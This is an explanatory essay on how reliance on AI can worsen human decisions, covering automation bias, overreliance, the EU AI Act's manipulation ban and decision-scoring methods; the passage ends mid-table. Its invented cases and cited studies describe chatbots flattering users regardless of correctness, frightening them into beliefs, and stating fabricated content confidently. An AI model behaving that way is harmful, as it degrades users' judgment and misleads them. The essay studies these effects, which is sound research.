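# Judgment-impairing conditions: how reliance on AI can worsen human decisions, and how to measure it

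## What judgment is and how AI comes between people and their information

A judgment-impairing condition is a feature of a person's information environment, or of their interaction with an AI system, that lowers the expected quality of their decisions relative to a stated baseline. The term is a descriptive label for problems that researchers mostly study one at a time, under names such as overreliance, sycophancy and information overload.

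Many people are exposed to such conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, though the share is probably still below a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a structured survey of expert opinion) with 272 participants, includes overreliance and unsafe use among its risks. One anonymous expert in the study said overreliance grows silently and reinforces itself. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but if it is right, waiting for complaints is a poor way to find the problem.

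### Judgment, decision and decision quality

Judgment means forming a view about something uncertain, such as how likely a rash is to be an allergy or whether a used car is worth its price. Deciding means acting on such a view, though people can also act against their judgment, for example by buying a car they know is overpriced. Decision quality is how well a decision serves the decision-maker's goals given the information available, regardless of how it turns out.

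In a hypothetical case, a patient must choose between two drugs with the same price and side effects. Drug A helps 90 of every 100 patients like her, and drug B helps 60. She takes A, and it does nothing for her. She was unlucky, but her decision was good, and with the same knowledge she should choose A again.

Now suppose that she got the figures from an AI summary that had swapped them. She takes B and recovers, so nobody complains, although the summary cut her chance of recovery from 90 to 60 per cent. Her recovery alone would never reveal this drop, but it would show among a thousand patients with the same faulty summary, because about 600 of them would recover instead of 900. "The information available" also has to include what she could have had without the summary, here the leaflet in the box, because judged only by what was on the screen, her reasoning was faultless. Anyone who claims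 that her judgment was impaired therefore has to state what they are comparing it with.

### Where AI comes in

An AI-mediated information environment is one in which AI systems select, summarise, generate or rank what a person sees before deciding. Direct advice is the most visible form, as when someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job offer and gets a recommendation. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) define advice as any opinion or information that an advisor shares with a decision maker for a specific decision problem. This includes numerical estimates and guidance on how to decide. A person who asks for advice in any form at least knows that she is getting it and can discount it.

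Summaries and search answers are harder to discount. A reader who gets one paragraph in place of ten web pages cannot see what it leaves out or whether the pages disagreed. Drafted text, such as a letter or report, enters later in the work. It comes with a framing, and perhaps a conclusion, that the person who requested it would not have reached by herself, and correcting it takes more effort than leaving it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. The citations came from a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind today's chatbots.

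Ranked feeds act earlier than any of these, because they determine what comes to a person's attention before she asks anything. Alerts interrupt her during a task and direct her attention to one thing at the expense of others. She also reads content that other people made with AI, such as a product review or a colleague's memo. She may not know that AI was involved, and so may not adjust for it. Feeds and other people's AI-made content fit the definition of advice poorly because they aren't addressed to the reader's particular decision, so research on advice covers only some of the ways AI comes between people and their information.

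### What people learned from automation

Engineers who automated chemical plants, power stations and cockpits met an earlier version of the problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who automates everything he can still leaves the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when he has to take over. He also needs more skill than usual then, because something is wrong with the plant.

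Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the task, the human monitor has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", with no good way to tell which of the computer's decisions to accept.

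Bainbridge also reported a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. So an aid can harm people who do not rely on it, and a study that looks only for blind obedience would miss that harm. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument about physical plant, based on earlier studies and on practice. It gives good reason to look for the same effects in people who write or diagnose with AI, but whether they occur there has to be tested separately.

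In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate functions without enough regard for the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks remain. They found that false alarms commonly lead to disuse. In an invented example, a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 hours, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also goes off in 2 per cent of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours there would be 99 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 5 alarms in 100 would be real. Operators who learn to ignore this alarm are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will eventually ignore it when there is a real fault.

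*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, noted that research had found both failures to be common among operators. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

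Lee and See's more lasting contribution is to distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the observable act of using what the system offers. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system and still leave it off because engaging it takes too long, and a tired employee may paste in an answer she doubts because the deadline is in ten minutes. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

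Automation bias is people's tendency to favor suggestions from automated systems and ignore contradictory information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. It leads to errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because no prompt came. A writer who relies on a spell-checker can make both, by accepting a wrong correction or by missing a misspelling it didn't flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a human. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015.

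The two sound contradictory, and the evidence on which prevails is mixed; some experiments find that people prefer the algorithm. Experience with the system probably explains part of this. People become careless about checking a system after it has performed well for a long time, and they drop it after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still better than they are. The same person could plausibly do both within a month.

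### The judge-advisor setup

Most experiments on AI advice borrow their design from research on human advice. A participant, the "judge", answers a question alone, sees the answer of an "advisor", and then gives a final answer, over which she has sole authority. In an invented example, she estimates the distance between two cities as 400 km, sees the advisor's estimate of 600 km, and settles on 500 km, halfway between the two. Another participant would have answered 600 km without advice, so his final answer matches the advisor's even though he did not rely on it. An experimenter who saw only the final answers would wrongly conclude that he relied on the advice more than she did.

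The usual reference for the design is *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, by Sniezek and Buckley (1995). Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) reviewed the early literature in *Advice taking and decision-making*, and Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 empirical studies from 2006 to 2020. Experimenters often compare the judge's final answer with the average of the judge's initial answer and the advisor's. If both make unbiased, independent errors with the same variance σ², this average has an error variance of only σ²/2. An advisor who is much more accurate than the judge should get more than half the weight, so equal weighting is not the right standard for every AI system.

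The design gives clear results, but under artificial conditions. Kämmer and colleagues found that 81.8 per cent of the studies used laboratory experiments and only 22.4 per cent used field data. A typical experiment takes minutes, with a small payment at stake, and participants receive advice from an anonymous stranger whether they want it or not. Recording a first answer may also change what people do next. Judges tend to give their own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants, so someone who has just committed to 400 km may resist changing that estimate. Many people who open a chatbot have not yet formed a view. The laboratory figures could understate their reliance, though the experiments can't show by how much.

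### What changed with conversational AI

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, studies with an AI system as the advisor multiplied around 2020, and most used systems that predict one label from a fixed set. Participants could accept or reject the label. Conversational AI fits this pattern poorly. An LLM asked to help choose between two options may argue for both, or recommend one for reasons that vary in quality. If a user accepts one of its arguments but rejects its recommendation, it is unclear whether she has relied on the LLM. Over a twenty-turn conversation, there may be no single moment when the LLM gives its advice, because its earlier replies have already shaped how she asks the question.

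An LLM states fabricated content as fluently and confidently as fact, so its answers lack the cues, such as hesitation, that help people spot an unreliable human advisor. It also adapts to users and often comes to agree with what they already believe. Lee and See used the word "specificity" for trust that attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole. This kind of trust is hard to develop in a general-purpose chatbot, which answers questions on almost anything, from tax to grief to organic chemistry, in the same window. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that answered expert-level science questions yet struggled to count the objects in an image. A user who sees a system succeed at the first task has no reason to suspect that it may struggle with the second.

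How much harm results is much less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that empirical evidence is thin and that known harms are often isolated cases. They attribute this partly to a lack of valid measures, which may well be so, but a lack of measures is not evidence of harm. Their own figures come from 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database that three language models labelled for overreliance. The number of overreliance incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, while their share of all incidents did not fall. Wider use of AI could produce that pattern even if people were no less careful than before.

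They also argue that better systems will not make the problem go away, because the remaining errors become more convincing and harder to catch as systems improve. This is a real effect, but total harm need not rise. In a hypothetical case where a system's error rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent and the share of errors that users catch falls from 60 to 20 per cent, uncaught errors drop from 4 to 1.6 per cent of answers. Harm would grow only if people also handed over many more decisions, or much more important ones, and both are plausible.

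### Conditions, biases and errors

Several conditions may make decisions worse. The way advice is presented can invite overreliance, which means following advice when it is wrong or when the person's own information should have prevailed. (Underreliance, the rejection of advice that is right, also leads to worse decisions.) Polished answers can create false confidence, making people surer than their record of being right justifies. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, whereas persuasion offers reasons and evidence. Information overload occurs when more information, or less time to process it, lowers decision quality. People who use a system for a long time can lose the skill they need when it fails, as in Bainbridge's control rooms. When many people consult the same system,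 they can all make the same mistake at once, with few independent opinions left to expose it.

A condition is something that a designer or an experimenter can vary, whereas a bias is a tendency in the person and an error is a single result. For example, a doctor may read X-rays with an AI suggestion already on the screen. The condition is that the suggestion appears before she has looked at the image. Her automation bias is her readiness to go along with it, which does no harm when the suggestion is right. The error is recording a fracture in a bone that is whole, which she might have done without the AI. Overreliance is a pattern of behaviour, and the condition is whatever in the setting brings it on. The distinction is useful in research because experimenters can assign conditions at random. If a hospital randomly assigns doctors to see either the image or the suggestion first, and one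 group makes more errors than chance would explain, the order is the likely cause.

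## How to decide whether a condition impairs judgment

If doctors report more fractures in unbroken bones when they see the AI's suggestion first, most people would readily say that the order impaired their judgment. Other cases are harder to agree on because "impaired" can mean that a person's decisions got worse, that someone bypassed her reasoning, that her beliefs are false or her choices are no longer her own, or that she can no longer decide well without help. The European Union's AI Act has another test with its own conditions.

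Four invented cases show the differences. A woman photographs the moles on her skin and lets an app decide which ones to show a doctor. She would decide correctly for 70 of every 100 moles on her own, and the app decides correctly for 90. A sailor who has steered by GPS for twenty years can no longer work out his position from the stars. A smoker who always dismissed the statistics comes to believe that cigarettes endanger his life after a chatbot describes a death from lung cancer so vividly that he can think of nothing else. A borrower correctly works out that a fixed-rate loan suits her better than a variable one, and a chatbot calls her reasoning brilliant, though it would have praised the opposite conclusion just as warmly.

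### Outcome

The simplest test is whether people decide worse with the feature than without it. A single result may be due to luck, as with the patient whose summary had swapped two figures, so the test has to cover many decisions of the same kind. The woman with the app makes 20 more correct decisions in every 100 with it than without it, so the app clearly doesn't impair her judgment by this test.

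Whether relying on GPS impairs a sailor's judgment depends on how often GPS fails and on whom he is compared with. Suppose GPS saves him an hour on each of 99 voyages, but he loses ten hours on the hundredth, when it fails and he has to wait for help. He is 89 hours ahead of a sailor who steers by the stars, but ten hours behind one who uses GPS and has kept up the old skill (less whatever time the practice took). If the failure wrecks the ship, he may be worse off than both.

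If fear leads the smoker to give up cigarettes, he decides better than before. But fear would have worked equally well for a false claim, so people who use this chatbot benefit only as long as the things it frightens them about are true. The borrower makes the choice she would have made anyway, so the praise does her no harm this time, but it might over many such questions. Suppose 70 of every 100 of her first answers are right, and she normally catches 15 of the 30 mistakes by checking. If praise stops her from checking, she drops from 85 right answers to 70.

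An outcome test also needs some way to find out which decisions were right. A biopsy can show whether a mole was dangerous, but no comparable test can show a woman whether she should leave her husband, even though she might have especially good reason to wonder how consulting a chatbot affected her judgment.

### Process

Many people would feel that something went wrong with the smoker even though he ended up believing the truth. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), offers a way to describe this. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the reasons it offers survive a person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately avoids that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. In their view, manipulation always causes *process harm*, because it does not respect the person's ability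 to deliberate. It causes *outcome harm* only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. They call process harm "pro tanto", which means it always counts against an act, though something else could outweigh it.

On this account, manipulation induces a "faulty mental state", a phrase from the philosopher Robert Noggle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an early version of his view, from 1996, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something less relevant to the choice. So the chatbot can still be manipulating the smoker even though his belief is true. His emotions are at fault if he is more frightened than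 the danger warrants, and his attention is at fault if he is so absorbed by the deathbed that he never considers how to quit. Massimo Renzo, another philosopher in the entry, also counts it as manipulation to get someone to do what he has good reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

Frightening people is not always manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking do not obviously manipulate anyone, even when they contain no new information. Lung cancer is frightening, and people who were unconcerned before seeing the pictures may have been less afraid than they should have been. Whether a chatbot is wrong to frighten a user depends partly on whether the fear fits the risk, so even a test of how a decision was influenced can require knowing the facts.

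It also requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. One candidate is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages and hypnosis (as people imagine them) but not guilt trips. If manipulation instead includes every non-rational influence, then dressing up for a job interview counts. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits misdirection but not a teenager openly nagging for a new phone. Other writers define it as pressure that stops short of coercion, which fits the nagging but not the misdirection. A researcher counting manipulative chatbot replies has to choose one of these definitions, and her count will depend on which she chooses.

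AI also raises the problem of intention. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and knows that they are bad. If the borrower takes the chatbot's praise as evidence, she now has a bad reason for a sound conclusion. But a chatbot that learned to praise people in training, because users liked it, may not be trying to mislead anyone. On a strict reading of Mills's account, nobody manipulated her, although the effect on her is the same as if someone had. For research on judgment, it makes more sense to leave intention out and study what the replies contain and how they affect the reader.

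Akbulut and colleagues have a practical reason to look at process as well as outcomes. Before releasing a model, a developer can observe its behaviour but not its effect on the public. If manipulative behaviour predicted changes in people's beliefs and actions, developers could use it as an early warning. But in the team's experiment, the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict its success, so measuring process is not a reliable substitute for measuring outcomes.

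### Authenticity

A person can have her facts right and not have been tricked, yet still do something she doesn't really want. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions are misaligned with her values. By values they mean deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences. An interaction with an AI assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these three directions. They chose these elements because each can lead people to do things they later regret.

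Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might leave her factual beliefs alone but pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs override the environment. Or she might understand what the forest is and care about it, but be short of time and ask the assistant to draft a public comment that then fails to say what she thinks. The opposite mistakes would be just as disempowering, such as an assistant talking a supporter of the development out of her own view.

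Much ordinary AI use does not meet the definition. Sharma and colleagues hold that deference is not disempowering in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and patients often treat doctors as authorities. It is disempowering when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgments or actions at odds with the person's values. They say the same of deskilling, and give the example of someone who gains GPS and loses the ability to navigate by the stars. By their test, the sailor is not disempowered, and neither is the woman with the app, because her beliefs about her moles have become more accurate. The smoker believes something true and, assuming he values his health above cigarettes, acts on his values when he quits. The borrower is right about the loan, but if the praise convinces her that she has a gift for finance, she has acquired a false belief about herself.

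It's harder to say when a value judgment is inauthentic. People change their minds about what matters by talking to others, and a friend who gets someone to care about forests has not necessarily disempowered her. The forest example is different because the pressure works without the person noticing, so the authenticity test seems to need some of the process test to tell a change of heart from a distortion. Conversations also rarely reveal the user's values. In their analysis of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measure disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did. They treat later regret as a sign that the distortion happened, but a user whose values the assistant has permanently changed may never feel regret.

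### Capacity

Bainbridge's operators could no longer run the plant by hand. While the plant ran smoothly, they made no bad decisions, nobody manipulated them, and their values had not changed. But under the capacity test they were already impaired, because the test measures how well a person would decide without the aid.

Sharma and colleagues reject this as a test of disempowerment, which "concerns outcomes, not capacities". The woman whose AI-drafted comment misstated her view of the forest was disempowered even though she could still write an accurate one herself. But when they explain why unlucky circumstances don't count as disempowerment, they write that what matters is the capacity to sense, evaluate and respond. The two statements are consistent if the first refers to particular skills and the second to a general ability to see one's situation clearly and act on one's values. They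 do count the loss of a skill when that general ability depends on it.

How much a lost skill matters depends on what else the person used it for. The sailor used the stars to find his position, but he could also have used them to discover that his GPS was wrong. A crew with no other way to navigate has little chance of noticing a malfunction like the one on the *Royal Majesty*. Similarly, if the woman with the app stops looking at her own skin, she may lose the ability to spot a mole that the app has misclassified, although no single decision to follow the app left her worse off. One frightening or flattering conversation is unlikely to make the smoker or the borrower lose a skill in this way, but years of them might.

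However, the capacity test used alone classifies too many conditions as impairing judgment. An accountant who can't do long division on paper has lost a skill, but her clients' accounts are no worse for it.

### The law

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

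1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses at least one of the three kinds of technique.
3. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In the EU's ban on manipulative AI, the European Commission reads "appreciable" impairment as a substantial reduction in the ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. To make an informed decision, a person must know the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Authorities should normally consider an average member of the affected group, but they may consider particular people if the manipulation is personalised. The ban does not require intent,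 so it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data. It may not cover a chatbot that merely makes things up occasionally, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

None of the four invented cases would break this law. The app and the GPS use none of the techniques. The borrower would have chosen the fixed rate anyway. The smoker's chatbot may well use a manipulative technique, but it does him no significant harm. The Commission discusses a very similar case, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It falls outside the ban because their discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. Akbulut and colleagues would presumably see process harm there. The Commission wants a narrow reading of the bans partly because breaking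 them carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Its guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 14 addresses overreliance more directly, but it contains no test of whether anyone's judgment has suffered. It requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing these systems to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The objection is convincing, because a caseworker with ten seconds per file may accept the system's output even if they know about automation bias.

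The ban on manipulation, one of nine prohibited practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 14 does not apply yet. It is one of the duties for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*), which the EU postponed in July 2026 without changing their substance. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date will generally come under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

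### Where the verdicts differ

| Case | Outcome | Process | Authenticity | Capacity | Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to a more accurate app | Not impaired | Not impaired | Not impaired | Not impaired yet | Not prohibited |
| Losing a skill that GPS replaces | Depends on GPS failures and on the comparison | Not impaired | Not impaired | Impaired | Not prohibited |
| Being frightened into a true belief | Not impaired | Impaired if the fear is excessive or crowds out other thoughts | Not impaired | Not impaired | Not prohibited |
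| Being flattered in a correct belief | Not impaired this time; impaired over many decisions if she stops checking | Impaired if she takes praise as evidence | Not impaired, unless she comes to overrate herself | Not impaired | Not prohibited |

Some of these disagreements shrink when the outcome test covers a long enough period. People who worry about the sailor's lost skill are probably thinking of the day GPS fails, and a test that includes that day will detect the loss. Similarly, praising the borrower whether or not the borrower is right does no harm in the one case where the borrower was right, but the harm becomes visible over a hundred cases.

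The smoker's case is different because it involves a moral disagreement, which no experiment on decision quality could settle. If a chatbot frightened people only into true beliefs, and only when acting on them did them good, someone who cares about outcomes would have no objection, but someone who thinks people are entitled to make up their own minds still would. Such a chatbot would be hard to find in practice, because people's own scrutiny helps stop false claims, and a technique that gets around it will let in false claims along with true ones.

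### Is deferring to a better judge good judgment?

The case of the woman with the app raises an objection to treating reliance on AI as impaired judgment. If the app judges moles better than she does, she does best to follow it, and researchers who count her agreement as a sign of impairment are penalising a sensible decision.

Much of this objection is right. People sensibly defer to doctors and maps, and a study that treated all agreement with AI as overreliance would be worthless. But the objection assumes that she knows nothing the app doesn't. Suppose she has noticed that 20 of her 100 moles changed in the past month, which a single photograph can't show. The app is right about 78 of the 80 unchanged moles and 12 of the 20 changed ones, or 90 in all. On her own, she is right about 53 of the unchanged moles and 17 of the changed ones, or 70 in all. Always following the app is therefore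 much better than ignoring it. But if she followed it on the unchanged moles and trusted herself on the changed ones, she would be right about 95. Always following the app gets five fewer right than that, and whether this counts as an impairment depends on the benchmark.

She also needs a reason to think the app is better. If she follows an accurate app because its logo looks professional, she is lucky, because she would have followed a bad app just as readily. A published test of the app on skin like hers would be a proper reason. Such reasons are harder to find for a general-purpose chatbot because its abilities are uneven.

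Someone who asks an AI system to choose between a treatment that lengthens her life and one that leaves her more comfortable is handing over a question about her values, and accuracy about the medical facts does not qualify the system to answer it. Deferring is therefore itself a decision, which people can make well or badly. Sharma and colleagues draw a comparison with a patient whose doctor controls both the treatments she can get and much of what she understands about her own health. This creates a potential for disempowerment, but whether she is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what she considers her best interest. Medical institutions train doctors in ethics because of this risk.

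### A working definition

A judgment-impairing condition is a feature that someone could change and that lowers the expected quality of a person's decisions compared with a stated alternative. Quality is judged by the person's own goals.

The feature has to be variable because otherwise nobody could test its effect or remove it. The comparison has to be explicit because a different comparison can change the verdict. The sailor, for example, does better than one colleague and worse than another.

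Expected loss means the average loss over many decisions of the same kind, including those where the aid fails. Bypassed reasoning and lost skill matter under this definition when they make losses more likely. This choice of definition leaves out some possible wrongs. For example, a smoker whom a reliably truthful chatbot scares into quitting may have been wronged, but his judgment isn't impaired in this sense. Researchers who care about that wrong should record it separately, because averaging it into a decision-quality score would hide it.

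Judging decisions by the person's own goals keeps the researcher's preferences out of the assessment. For example, a smoker who knows the risks and would rather smoke is not deciding badly. But this standard has the same difficulty as the authenticity test when the AI system changes the person's goals. It helps to ask people what they want before the conversation and again later, when they know how the system influenced them. The two answers may differ, though, and neither is automatically the right one.

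The borrower's goal is to get the cheaper loan. The feature is praise that she gets whether or not she is right, and the comparison is the same chatbot without the praise. Her expected loss is 15 right answers in every 100, even though her decision about this loan was correct.

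## How to score the quality of a decision

The borrower's loss of 15 right answers in every 100 is easy to count because each question has a right answer and every mistake matters equally. Many decisions are harder to score. Missing a cancer does far more harm than ordering a needless biopsy, and nobody can look up whether a person should have changed jobs. To measure how much worse a decision is, a researcher has to specify what options the person had, what they knew, and how much each possible result was worth to them.

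### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, define a decision problem by its parts:

- The *state* is the fact that is uncertain when the person decides, such as whether it will rain.
- The *actions* are the options open to her.
- The *signal* is the information she sees, which may include an AI prediction.
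- The *data-generating model* gives the probability of each combination of signal and state. It covers both how common rain is and how well the signal predicts it.
- The *scoring rule*, or payoff function, gives a value to each action in each state.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one, 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and none otherwise. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home loses 100p points on average and taking it loses 50(1 − p), so she should take it whenever p is above one third.

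Suppose it rains on 30 of every 100 mornings, and the sky is cloudy on 24 of the wet mornings and 14 of the dry ones (invented figures). Someone who never looks at the sky should leave the umbrella at home, because the 30 per cent chance of rain is below one third. She loses an average of 30 points a morning. Someone who looks should take the umbrella only when it is cloudy, because it rains on 24 of the 38 cloudy mornings but only 6 of the 62 clear ones. In 100 mornings she carries it needlessly 14 times and gets wet 6 times, so she loses 1,300 points, or 13 a morning. Looking at the sky is therefore worth 17 points a morning. Guo and colleagues define the value of an AI prediction in the same way, as the best average payoff with it minus the best average payoff without it.

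Researchers should compare a person's choice with the best choice given the information she had at the time. If she takes an umbrella because the morning is cloudy and the day stays dry, she was merely unlucky, like a patient who takes the better drug and doesn't improve.

Comparing a person's decision with the best choice is fair only if the person had enough information to find that choice. Hullman and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which participants decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, but not how often flights are late. Even an ideal reasoner could not work out the chance of a delay from this information, so a participant who follows a wrong prediction has not shown bias. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants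 enough information in at least one condition. Participants in the other 29 may well have decided badly, but the results don't show whether they used poor judgment or made reasonable guesses about an unclear task.

### Accuracy, payoff and confidence

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. It is a good measure when all mistakes are about equally bad, but it can mislead when they aren't. Suppose one weather app is wrong on 20 of 100 mornings, each time because it forecast a dry day and it rained. Another is wrong on 30, each time because it forecast rain and the day was dry. With the umbrella payoffs, following the first app loses 2,000 points and following the second loses 1,500, so a study that reported only accuracy would rank the worse app higher.

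Accuracy also ignores how sure people are, which the Brier score takes into account. The score is the squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A person who is 90 per cent confident in a false claim scores 0.9², or 0.81, while one who is 50 per cent confident scores 0.25. If the claim were true, 90 per cent confidence would score 0.01.

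People get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes a claim with probability q and reports r expects a score of q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r². The derivative with respect to r is 2(r − q), so the expected score is lowest when r equals q. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The absolute difference between the report and the truth is not a proper score, because someone who is 70 per cent sure would expect 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r, which is lowest when they claim complete certainty.

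The Brier score can show harm that accuracy does not. Suppose a reader is right about 70 of 100 claims and gives 70 per cent confidence each time. Her average score is 0.21. After a month of reading polished AI summaries, she is still right about 70 but now gives 95 per cent confidence, and her score worsens to 0.27. That is worse than the 0.25 she would get by giving 50 per cent confidence every time.

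Good beliefs do not guarantee good actions. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people shared 16 per cent of the headlines they had identified as false. A test of whether an AI system helps people recognise false headlines would not measure whether they still share them.

Payoffs should reflect the person's own goals, but researchers often don't know exactly how she weighs one mistake against another. Guo and colleagues propose repeating the analysis for every proper scoring rule and reporting the worst case. This helps when the facts are known and only the weights are in doubt.

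### Choosing a benchmark

In an invented example, an editor marks 100 claims as true or false. She gets 70 right alone, and an AI system gets 85 right. When she sees the AI's answers before giving her own, she gets 80 right. The best possible use of her knowledge and the AI's answers would get 90 right.

| Benchmark | Right answers | The editor's 80 compared with it | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
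| Editor alone | 70 | Gain of 10 | Is she better off with the AI than without it? |
| AI alone | 85 | Loss of 5 | Should the AI decide instead? |
| Best use of both | 90 | Shortfall of 10 | How much could she gain by using the AI better? |

A newspaper choosing whether to buy the system should look at the gain of 10. If it is considering letting the system check claims by itself, it should look at the loss of 5. Law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation in some work, and then the AI's own score matters less. The shortfall of 10 is most useful to someone designing the software or training the editor.

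An AI system can help people overall and still contain a judgment-impairing condition. To judge a single feature, a researcher needs to compare the AI with the same AI without that feature, as with the borrower's chatbot. Suppose the editor's AI never expresses doubt, and she would get 86 out of 100 right if it flagged the answers it was unsure of. Without the flags she gets 80, which is more than she gets with no AI, but the missing flags still impair her judgment by 6 right answers in 100.

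Experiments show that the choice of baseline matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Assistance raised people's accuracy by 14 points but left them 4 points below the AI. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

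### Splitting the shortfall

The editor could fall short of 90 because she follows the AI too rarely or too often, or because she follows it on the wrong claims. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these causes by comparing her with an ideal user who sees the same claims and the same two sets of answers. The ideal user knows how reliable the editor and the AI are on each kind of claim, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

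Only disagreements matter for this purpose. Suppose that the editor and the AI agree on 75 claims and are both right on 65 of them. They disagree on another 25, of which the AI is right on 20 and the editor on 5. Those 5 are all about her home town, where she knows she is more reliable. An ideal user would follow the AI on the 20 and the editor on the 5, and so get 90 claims right (65 + 25). Real cases are rarely this clear-cut, so even an ideal user would normally get some of the disagreements wrong. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the user follows the AI, so the ideal level in this example is 20 out of 25, or 80 per cent.

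Three editors could each get 80 right in very different ways:

| | Follows the AI | Right when following it | Right when keeping her own answer | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant editor | 10 of 25 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 10 points | 0 points |
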